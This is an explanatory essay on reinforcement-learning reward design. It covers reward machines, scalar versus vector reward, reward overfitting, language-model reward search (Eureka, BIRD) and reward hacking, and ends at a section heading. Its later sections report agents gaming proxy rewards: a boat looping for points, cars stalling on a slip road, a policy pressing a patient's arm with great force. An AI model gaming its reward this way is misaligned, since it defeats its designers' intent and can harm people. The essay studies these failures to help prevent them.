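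Reward machines keep only the memory a task needs. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of an agent that must find equipment, then platinum or gold, and take the metal to a marketplace for a reward. The machine has five memory states: the start, equipment found, platinum found, gold found and finished. Ordinary learning algorithms can then treat each pair of an environment state and a memory state as one state, which gives them at most five times as many states as before. Standard reward machines output fixed numbers and cannot represent noisy rewards, so the paper develops a stochastic version. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) instead extends the machines by letting chance affect which memory state comes next.

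Memory within an episode does not help with every metric. Suppose two passengers want the same taxi each morning, each morning is one episode, and the metric is the lower of their two chances of getting it. A policy that always picks the same passenger scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5. Under any reward function, even one based on the full history of the morning, the expected return of flipping a coin is halfway between the returns of always picking the first passenger and always picking the second, so it cannot be higher than both. If an episode lasted a month, the state could include each passenger's number of rides, and a reward could favour taking turns.

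Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, draw this distinction with two formulas. For a return G and a non-linear function f, a metric can have the form E[f(G)] or f(E[G]). The first applies f to each episode's return and then averages the results, so a running total of the return in the state is enough to express the metric as a reward. The second averages the returns over episodes before applying f, and no record of a single episode contains that average.

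Penalizing risk can involve both problems. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first gets 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the metric is the average return minus three times its variance, always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward scores 1, because the return is always 1. This better policy has to remember the first reward. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth condition and note that a larger state overcomes it. But a variance penalty also violates independence. If each policy is mixed half and half with a guaranteed return of 10, the scores become about −48.8 and −55.3, which reverses their order. Adding memory therefore makes it possible to recover the best policy here, but no reward reproduces the metric's whole ranking of lotteries.

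### Learning a reward from the metric

Instead of guessing hidden numbers, a designer can let a program learn a reward that serves the metric. Qian and colleagues built such a program, LR4GPM, for metrics of this form:

metric = ρ(E[ν(τ)])

Here ν (nu) gives each trajectory τ one or more scores, which need not be sums over steps, and ρ (rho) combines the averages of these scores into one number. For the advertisements, ν would return cost and sales, and ρ would divide one average by the other.

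LR4GPM trains a network that outputs one or more rewards for each step, and a polynomial, ρ̂, that turns the learned returns into an estimate of the metric. It then repeats three stages:

1. It draws groups of stored trajectories and keeps those that score best on the true metric. It then adjusts the network and the polynomial to reduce the squared error, [ρ(average ν) − ρ̂(average learned return)]².
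2. It holds the learned reward fixed and trains the policy to increase ρ̂, using a version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. It makes several updated copies of the policy, 16 in the harder tests, and measures each on the true metric. It keeps the best one and stores new trajectories from it.

The estimate only has to be accurate for behaviour close to the current policy's, so the program keeps refining it as the policy changes. The agent learns from a blend of the current reward network and an older copy, so that sudden changes in the reward don't disrupt training.

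| Test | Metric | Comparison | Result for LR4GPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four simulated robots | Discounted sum of the usual rewards | PPO with those rewards | Nearly as good on three, better on one |
| Data-centre network | log(throughput) − log(delay) | PPO with a hand-written reward | Better, but slower to learn |
| Simulated driving | Safety, time, lane position and distance | PPO with the rewards of a competition's winner and runner-up | Better than both |

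LR4GPM did better on one robot, Reacher, an arm that moves its fingertip to a target. Qian and colleagues attribute this to Reacher's own reward being sparse. That explanation is doubtful, because their appendix defines the reward as a penalty for distance and effort, which gives feedback at every step.

The driving metric multiplies the share of trips without a serious infraction by a score for speed. Saving time on one trip is therefore worth more if the policy rarely crashes on its other trips. When the researchers made PPO learn a single scalar reward for this metric, it did worse than LR4GPM, and they present this result as evidence against the reward hypothesis. The evidence is weak because a program may fail to find a suitable reward even if one exists. The two competition rewards were also scalar, and both led to good driving.

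Part of LR4GPM's lead may come from its third stage, which tests candidate policies on the true metric. Removing this selection lowered its driving score, and the agents with competition rewards used plain PPO. The method also requires the designer to know the metric's form.

### Is a single number enough?

The best-known dispute about scalar reward concerns a different hypothesis, proposed by Silver and colleagues, that intelligence and its abilities can arise from maximising reward in a rich enough environment. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that got +1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing and 0 before the end. It learned openings, tactics and endgames without a separate reward for each. They add that a scalar can represent attitudes to risk and weighted combinations of objectives, and they prefer one general method to special methods for tasks with several objectives.

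Vamplew and colleagues reply that scalar reward is the special case, since it is a vector with only one entry. They also object that weighted sums cannot find every compromise. Suppose one driving policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, a second scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and a third scores 4 for both. If the weights add up to 1, the third policy always gets a weighted sum of 4, while at least one of the others gets 5 or more. No weighting selects the third policy, though a designer who judges each trip by its lower score would choose it.

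How much this matters depends on whether the designer cares about averages across trips or about each trip. Flipping a coin between the two extreme policies gives an average of 5 on both objectives, which beats the compromise if only averages matter. A designer who wants every trip to be balanced could still use a scalar reward to favour the compromise, by giving it at the end of the trip and setting it equal to the lower of the two totals. But this reward requires memory of both totals and is no longer a weighted sum.

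Their evidence from biology is less convincing. They argue that animals do not trade off objectives at a fixed rate, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. But a scalar reward function can depend on hunger, as every reward function in Hungry Thirsty does.

The practical case for vector rewards is stronger. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when people change their priorities, and can report which trade-off it made. Vamplew and colleagues also expect designers to find it easier to specify several rewards than one that captures everything, though they do not test this on people. Someone still has to decide how to combine the objectives.

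*Reward is enough* argues that many different rewards would produce similar abilities, so its hypothesis does not depend on finding one particular reward. A designer with a performance metric, however, needs a reward that produces the right trade-offs. An agent could therefore become very capable by maximising a scalar reward and still do badly on the designer's metric. Satinder Singh and Doina Precup co-wrote both *Reward is enough* and the proof that some tasks have no Markov reward.

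Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, including vectors, reward machines and formulas in temporal logic. They found none that could express most of what the others could and was also easy to optimise with current methods. They also warn that many systems for learning rewards from people assume a Markov reward, because their reward models output one number for each step. If the state leaves out the courier's first route, such a model cannot represent the courier's task, however many comparisons people make.

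## What happens when a reward is tuned until the metric looks good?

Designers usually write a reward function, train an agent, watch what it does or measure it on the metric, then change the function and train again. They rarely derive the function from the metric. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) report in *Eureka* that, in the same survey, 89% considered their rewards suboptimal.

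The loop is expensive because every change requires a new training run. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly the search gets harder. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. The reward function paid for progress and for arriving, and subtracted a penalty for each step that broke a requirement. The researchers tried seven sizes for each penalty, from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times that scale, in every combination:

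| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did well on the main task |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

If a penalty was too small, the agent ignored the requirement, and if it was too large, the agent neglected the goal. Roy and colleagues propose that designers state the required rates directly and let the algorithm set the penalties. In the method's basic form, a penalty grows while the agent breaks its requirement more often than allowed and shrinks once the agent complies. The designer then chooses a number such as "1% of steps in lava", which is much easier to interpret than a penalty of 0.25.

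### The best reward depends on the learner

Singh and colleagues gave the search for a reward a formal statement, known as the optimal reward problem. In current notation, the designer looks for the reward function R that maximises

E[F(A(R))]

Here A(R) is the policy that a learning algorithm A produces when it trains on the reward R, and F is that policy's fitness, or score on the metric. This policy may be far from the best one under R. A reward that copies the metric exactly is a solution for a perfect learner, but a limited learner may score higher on the metric with a different reward.

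A misaligned reward function can work better than an aligned one for a short-sighted agent, as Knox's first grid example illustrates. The example gives 1 for each move towards the goal, which traps a far-sighted agent in a loop, but an agent with a discount factor of 0 walks straight to the goal. If the designer instead gave this short-sighted agent −1 for every step, which matches a metric of arriving quickly, all moves would look equally good to it and it would wander.

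*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) lists other limits, such as too little memory, computation or training data, and concludes that designers may want a reward that changes the optimal policy. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis also claim that well-designed internal rewards can improve the performance of limited agents. Singh and colleagues had found their rewards by testing thousands of functions one after another. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Lewis and Singh instead developed a method that adjusts the reward in small steps while the agent is running.

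The solution also depends on when the designer measures fitness. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) defines the problem over the agent's lifetime, which covers every episode until training ends. A reward that slowly produces a good policy can then score lower than one that immediately produces a mediocre policy. This is the right standard for a robot that has to work while it learns. If a robot trains in simulation and starts work afterwards, only the final policy matters.

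### Rewards that work with only one learner

If the best reward compensates for the limits of one learner, it may be a poor choice for another. Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. They compare two reward functions, r₁ and r₂, in the learning contexts (algorithm, settings and environment) that the designer tried, D₁, and in a wider range of contexts, D. The function r₁ is overfit to D₁ if some r₂ exists for which:

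E[M] with r₁ > E[M] with r₂, in D₁

E[M] with r₁ < E[M] with r₂, in D

As before, M is the metric. A designer who tries only the contexts in D₁ will choose r₁, although r₂ does better overall.

To see how common this is, they trained agents in Hungry Thirsty on 5,196 reward functions. Each function took its four values from a set of nine numbers between −1 and 1, and the researchers left out functions that obviously favoured staying at the water. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the future return of each action in each state. The researchers varied the discount factor and the learning rate, which determines how much each new experience changes the estimates. For each reward function and setting, they trained ten agents for 2,000 episodes and averaged their scores.

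The comparison of four algorithms used only 107 reward functions because neural networks take longer to train. Participants in the study wrote all 107, and all were valid in the easy layouts. The algorithms were Q-learning; DDQN, which uses a neural network for the same kind of estimate; and PPO and A2C, which adjust the policy itself. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes.

The researchers ranked the reward functions by score in each context and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau-b, a measure from −1 to 1 of how far two rankings agree, adjusted for ties. Without ties, a value of 0.12 means that two contexts put a random pair of reward functions in the same order about 56% of the time. Unrelated rankings would do so 50% of the time. The last column below makes this conversion for every value:

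| Contexts compared | Reward functions | Tau-b | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
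| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

How well a reward function did in one context barely predicted how well it would do in another. The best function usually changed too. With a discount factor of 0.99 it was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], and with 0.5 it was [−1, −1, 0, 1]. PPO and A2C were the only pair of algorithms that shared a best function. It was the metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1], and none of the experts' shaped rewards did better with either algorithm.

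Overfitting can make comparisons between algorithms unfair. Suppose researchers tune a reward function for their algorithm, then remove one component and see the score fall. The score may have fallen because the component is useful, or because they tuned the reward with that component in place. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. Designers can then tune the second reward freely, as long as they judge every agent by the first.

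### How much of the disagreement is overfitting?

Booth and colleagues define overfitting by the trajectories of the learned policy, but in these experiments they added up the metric over all training episodes. The score therefore mixes how fast an agent learns with how good it becomes. Three invented reward functions show the effect over 2,000 episodes, if agents score nothing until they have learned:

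| Reward function | Agent learns its policy by | Steps without hunger per episode afterwards | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Episode 500 | 120 | 180,000 |
| B | Episode 1,500 | 120 | 60,000 |
| C | Episode 100 | 60 | 114,000 |

Function C ranks above B, although B leads to a policy twice as good. If another learning rate made B's agent learn as fast as A's, the ranking would change even though the final policies stayed the same. The low tau-b values therefore show that a reward's overall usefulness during training depends on the context, but they are weaker evidence that the final policies differ as much.

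Chance also lowers the correlations, because each score is the average of only ten training runs. The reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, out of a possible million. Booth and colleagues then trained 30 more agents with each algorithm and reported the results as ranges, with midpoints of about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. They had picked this function because its two scores were so far apart, so some narrowing was likely, but the drop of about 93,000 for DDQN shows how unreliable an average of ten runs can be. Comparing two sets of runs in the same context would show how much of the disagreement comes from chance.

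However, chance cannot explain all of the results, and how well some reward functions work clearly depends on the learner. The function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] did badly with a discount factor of 0.99 and well with 0.8, and it did so again over 1,000 further runs. At the midpoints of the reported ranges, the agents were free of hunger on about 3% of all training steps with a discount factor of 0.99 and 24% with 0.8.

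The study tested only one environment, Hungry Thirsty, so it is less clear how far the result extends to others. The reward function there has only four numbers to tune, and functions with many terms might overfit more. On the other hand, the 107 functions used to compare algorithms had all passed a validity test, and functions of similar quality are harder to rank consistently than a mixture of good and bad ones.

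The same researchers checked whether their study participants had overfit their reward functions. They considered 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. They trained DDQN, PPO and A2C with fixed settings on every function each participant had tried. They counted a participant as having overfit if, with at least one algorithm, an earlier function produced over 20,000 more steps without hunger than the submitted one. By this standard, 15 of the 22 (68%) had overfit.

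Participant P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. Dividing the submitted function by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is similar to the first. The size of the rewards may have mattered more than their proportions.

This is a looser test than the formal definition. The researchers discarded the participants' own algorithms, so they did not check whether each submitted function had been the better choice in the setting where the participant tuned it. A participant who chose badly would also count as overfitting. The threshold of 20,000 is only four steps per episode, which is small compared with the variation between runs. Participants who had tried several functions also had several chances to cross it with three algorithms. The 68% figure shows that experts often passed over a function that would have worked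 better with some standard algorithm, but their tuning may not have been the cause.

### Language models that run the loop

Language models can write reward functions as code, so programs can now run the whole loop. Eureka, the program by Ma and colleagues, uses GPT-4 and works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the relevant source code of the simulator, without any existing reward function. It writes 16 reward functions.
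2. Eureka trains a policy on each function that runs without errors and scores the policy on the task metric.
3. It keeps the function with the best score and compiles a report on how the metric and each component of the reward changed during training. Ma and colleagues call this report a reward reflection.
4. GPT-4 receives the best function and the report, and writes 16 revised versions. The cycle then repeats.

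The researchers ran five searches for each task, each with five rounds and up to 80 reward functions. The reward reflection matters because a single score cannot show which part of a function needs to change. When GPT-4 received only the metric, the average score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

Generated reward code can be as hard to interpret as handwritten code. In one published example, GPT-4 added a term named "angular velocity penalty" to the reward for a robot hand turning an object. The term is zero up to a speed of 0.5. Above that it is e^(−5(speed − 0.5)), multiplied by −0.2 in the total. The name suggests that the penalty grows with speed, but it shrinks from 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 to about 0.001 at 1.5. Eureka selects functions by the metric alone, so a term like this can be kept if the trained policy scores well.

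Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with reward functions written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Eureka did at least as well on all nine tasks in one set and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks in another, which makes 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%. In the abstract, they state that Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks, so that figure seems to include ties.

All the final policies were trained with PPO, using settings that the benchmark's developers had tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka had also chosen its reward functions by testing dozens of them on the same metric, while each task had only one human function. The comparison does not show whether Eureka's rewards would keep their lead with a different algorithm, which is the concern with reward overfitting. The researchers also reported each run's best score among ten checkpoints, or saved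 versions of the policy, which may be higher than its score at the end of training.

### Which parts of the loop help?

Many similar programs followed, but they were hard to compare because each had its own set-up. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh, Anthropic and its fellows programme, introduces a benchmark called BIRD that runs them under the same conditions. It has 21 simulated tasks: ten for a robot arm (Meta-World), five for simple bodies that mostly have to move or balance (MuJoCo), four for a robot that helps a patient (Assistax), and two for a humanoid robot that has to walk or crawl (HumanoidBench).

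The researchers compared six methods, including Eureka. Five of them trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth, CARD, trained four. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions without seeing the reference reward, the handwritten reward function supplied with each task. REvolve did best on three of the four sets of tasks and came second to RDA on the fourth, HumanoidBench. No other method was consistently better than the rest.

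They then tested 30 design choices by adding them one at a time to up to three of the methods, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- keeping the last four turns of its exchange with the program
- ranking reward functions by task success
- using the checkpoint with the highest return under the reward function that trained it, instead of the final one

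With 95% confidence intervals, about one of 30 useless choices would look helpful by chance, so most of the four effects are probably real. Ranking by task success unsurprisingly helps on Meta-World, where success is also the benchmark score. The last choice is more interesting, because it uses the agent's own return to pick a policy that does better on the metric.

The researchers also built two methods, mainly by adding simple choices to RDA. They tried 24 combinations on four Meta-World tasks. Tuning a method by trial and error carries the same risk of overfitting as tuning a reward that way, so they repeated the final comparison without the tasks used during development. Their two methods still ranked first and second.

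Revising rewards in response to feedback made little difference on most Meta-World tasks. When Eureka could write 80 reward functions per task, it scored about the same whether it wrote them all in one round, without feedback, or in five rounds of 16. When it could write only 16, several rounds were better than one on three of the ten tasks. Ma and colleagues had earlier found that two rounds of 16 beat a single round of 32, and they called the revisions indispensable. The newer language model may need fewer corrections, and most of the Meta-World tasks may have been too easy to show a difference.

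Better scores did not come from rewards that were closer to the reference reward. The researchers measured the distance between reward functions with EPIC, which ignores potential-based shaping. On Meta-World, the generated rewards were about 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. Closeness to the reference also had almost no correlation with the benchmark score. This fits the optimal reward problem, in which the designer wants whatever reward works best for the learner. The reference is only one person's shaped reward, so there is no particular reason to expect a successful search to approach it.

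### When the metric rewards strange behaviour

All these searches depend on a score that someone else wrote. To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the BIRD paper's authors watched 257 video clips of trained policies. They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. They rated how fully the robot had completed the task and, except on MuJoCo, how natural its behaviour looked. The table gives average scores and completion ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rank correlation between the two:

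| Tasks | Clips | Average score | Average rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

A low correlation does not show whether the score or the rating is wrong, and the averages suggest different answers for the last two rows. On Assistax, the ratings were higher on average than the scores. The raters often could not see from the camera's distance whether the robot's tool was touching its target. The correlation is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.76.

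On HumanoidBench, the raters' judgments were much harsher than the scores, which in this comparison came from the reference reward. That reward combines an upright posture (or a low one, for crawling) with forward speed and low effort. Nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% on it, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. The raters gave the lowest possible mark for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings, so the nine looked no worse than the others. The problem is that they scored highly despite moving unnaturally. Because the raters disliked nearly everything, their ratings varied little, which could by itself keep the correlation low.

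Strange gaits might have come from the learning algorithm or from the generated rewards. To rule this out, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much of the reference reward as the learned policies. A designer who used the reference reward as the metric could therefore tune a reward function until the score looked excellent and still have a robot that doesn't walk.

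Some faults are invisible on video as well. A policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the Assistax reference reward, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. A person watching the video would not have reliably noticed this, but the policy did poorly on a separate Assistax reward that represents the patient's preferences.

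Replacing the metric with an automatic judge does not solve this. RDA never uses the benchmark score. It uses a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to rate frames from each video. Compared with the benchmark score, such a judge's ratings were off by about 0.42 on average for high-scoring policies, nearly twice the error of human ratings. The judge's errors were smaller for poor policies, so its guidance becomes less accurate as the search finds better ones.

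The researchers expect stronger search to widen the gap between scores and natural behaviour unless the feedback also covers naturalness. They did not test this, which would require comparing ratings from early and late rounds of the same searches. A small experiment with Eureka suggests that such feedback can help. Ma and colleagues had a person describe what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, and GPT-4 revised the reward function accordingly. They then showed 20 people videos of the resulting policy and of the one trained on Eureka's best reward for the metric. A large majority preferred the policy shaped by the person's comments, which ran a little more slowly but looked steadier and safer.

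## When does more reward mean a worse outcome?

The humanoid that hopped backwards scored well because its metric was poor. When the metric is sound, designers can learn a lot by comparing it with the return:

| | High performance metric | Low performance metric |
|---|---|---|
| **High return** | Success, as far as the metric can tell | A misspecified reward: the agent does what the function rewards, which is not the task |
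| **Low return** | A reward that understates good behaviour | A learning failure: the agent has not found what the function rewards |

The scale and zero point of a return are arbitrary, so a return is high only relative to the return of another policy under the same reward function, such as a human player or an earlier version of the agent.

When an agent fails to learn, the reward function may still be at fault. The reward may be too sparse to learn from, or a better learner might get a high return and still do badly on the metric. In the far layout of Hungry Thirsty, P23's reward function gives less reward to an agent that travels back and forth to the food than to one that never eats.

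*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) argues that behaviour that the reward undervalues matters little if it is complex, because training on the reward is unlikely to find it. Simple undervalued behaviour is more worrying, because an agent may find it early in training, leading designers to trust the reward, and then abandon it as it learns to get more reward.

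### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of a high return with a bad result, which comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would still reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

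The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

The score was both the agent's reward and the benchmark's metric, so by that metric the agent was a superhuman racer. Comparing the return with the metric could not have revealed the failure. Someone had to watch the boat or use a different measure, such as whether it finished the race.

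DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. The boat's reward has the same fault as the reward for Klassen's bicycle, which could earn more by riding back and forth than by arriving. Without discounting, potential-based rewards would have added up to zero over every lap of the lagoon.

OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, asking people to rate episodes, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. It warned that an agent using the last approach might learn from racing games that leaving the road deserves only a small penalty, then apply that penalty where leaving the road is dangerous. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of similar cases, reports that most experienced developers now expect reward functions to have loopholes. It advises them not to trust a new objective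 even after extensive testing.

### When is a reward hackable?

Researchers usually call the reward function an agent trains on the "proxy reward" and the one that expresses what the designers want the "true reward". In most real tasks, nobody can write down the true reward. In experiments, researchers write one, withhold it from the agent, and use it as the performance metric.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return:

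J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

The definition leaves out how training might get from one policy to the other, because nobody can predict that reliably. Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and gets a reward for each room:

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
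| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The one forgotten room is worth no more than either of the others |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic to the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen, which is worth more |

The two proxies marked "No" are safe only if the robot always cleans the same rooms. Take the third row, and suppose the robot can also act at random:

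| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean all three rooms | 4.5 | 3 |
| Clean only the kitchen | 2 | 1 |
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean everything with probability 0.4, otherwise nothing | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Both reward functions rank the three fixed policies in the same order. But a robot that switches from cleaning the kitchen every day to cleaning the whole house on 40% of days raises its proxy return from 1 to 1.2 and lowers its true return from 2 to 1.8.

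The kitchen is worth 44% of the full house under the true reward and 33% under the proxy, so any probability between those two figures would do. To leave no such range, the two rewards would have to give the same percentage for the kitchen and for every other policy. The proxy return would then be the true return multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, and the two functions would rank all policies identically. The only other safe proxy gives every policy the same return, so it is useless for choosing between them.

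Skalse and colleagues prove that the result also holds for policies with fixed action probabilities in each state, which cannot choose between policies at random once and then keep to that choice. It holds for any set of these policies in which the action probabilities can vary slightly in every direction, even if the set is limited to policies with close to the best return or to almost deterministic policies. For a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a small environment, there is always an unhackable proxy that is informative and differs from the true reward. But designers can seldom rely on this exception, because algorithms such as PPO train policies that choose actions probabilistically.

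Rescaling and correctly applied potential-based shaping are safe because they preserve the ranking of policies. Almost any other change to a reward makes it hackable, but knowing that a reward is hackable is little help in predicting how much harm it will do. The cleaning robot loses only 0.2, and an agent in training may never reach the pair of policies that makes its proxy hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and suggest ignoring small losses or considering how likely training is to reach each policy. They still conclude that designers should limit how hard an agent optimises a proxy, or which policies it can learn, and test the policy before using it.

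### More capable agents, lower true reward

Experiments can test whether agents find the harmful policies. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was the first systematic study of this. Skalse and colleagues believed it was also the first peer-reviewed paper specifically about reward hacking. Pan and colleagues used four simulated environments: motorway traffic with a few self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river.

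They wrote nine proxies with three kinds of fault. A misweighted proxy covers the right concerns but gives them the wrong importance. An ontological fault means that the proxy measures a different quantity for the same concept, such as speed for congestion. A fault of scope means that it measures the right thing in too small an area or over too short a time. The researchers then trained networks of different sizes on each proxy, with the largest having between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest:

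| Environment | Proxy | Fault | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
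| COVID-19 | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes, but not suddenly |

In one traffic task, cars join a motorway from a slip road, and the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged, which can raise this average. Suppose 19 cars drive at 20 metres per second if nobody merges and at 18 if a twentieth car does. If the twentieth car merges and matches their speed, the average over all 20 cars is 18. If it stops, the average is 19 × 20 / 20 = 19, but its passengers never arrive.

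The larger COVID-19 policies imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but people had to accept strict rules before they saw many signs of infection. Unlike the proxy, the true reward included this as a political cost.

More capability did not always lower the true reward. In Riverraid, larger networks trained to survive without shooting flew better and passed more checkpoints, which raised their game score, the true reward. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. The count of five harmful proxies also depends on how one measures capability. The Riverraid proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight was harmless as networks grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose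 and then fell.

The diabetes result depends on what counts as the outcome. The larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues considered a patient who cannot easily afford treatment, and made expected cost the true reward, with $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. *Correlated Proxies*, a later study by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), makes the patient's health the true reward and uses a proxy that prioritises saving money on insulin. Behaviour that counts as reward hacking in one study could therefore count as success in the other.

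The sudden drops, which Pan and colleagues call phase transitions, make it harder to forecast a large agent's behaviour from that of smaller ones. They tried to detect harmful policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small, trusted one, which in the merging task had a single hidden layer of four units. Each detector they tested did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025), a preprint covering 15 environments and five algorithms, reports better results for its detector. About 78% of the detector's alarms were correct, and it caught about 82% of the cases of reward hacking.

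A true reward that rises and then collapses is only one possible result of optimising a proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy can be wrong by a constant and still rank finished outputs perfectly, so choosing the output with the highest proxy score does no harm. In a task that the agent can end early, however, a constant added to every step can do harm, as the pole-balancing example showed. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects.

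### Why correlation is not enough

Checking whether a proxy correlates with the true reward can fail to catch a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs at each of two stages, one very early in training and one when the proxy reward was highest. The correlation was positive in most cases where the true reward fell, and it usually stayed high even after training. Among the environments they checked, it was negative only in the merging task with speed as the proxy.

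Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this problem. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it fits the behaviour they have in mind, which they represent by a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, with r above 0, over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for such a proxy gets a lower expected true return than the base policy:

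J_true(π) < J_true(π_base)

This definition sets a threshold that Skalse's lacks, so a mediocre policy is not hacking if it beats the base policy. It also excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward multiplied by −1.

The weakness of correlation is that the base policy decides which situations count. Suppose human drivers produce three traffic situations, again with invented numbers:

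| Situation | Share of time under human driving | Proxy reward (speed) | True reward (commuting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth traffic | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Slow traffic | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked slip road | 1% | 2 | −1 |

The correlation between the proxy and true rewards is 0.83, but a policy that keeps the slip road blocked gets the highest possible proxy reward and the lowest possible true reward. The correlation looks more reassuring when blocking is rarer. If human drivers blocked the slip road only 0.1% of the time, the correlation would rise to 0.98, but blocking the road would still maximize the proxy reward.

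### Staying close to familiar behaviour

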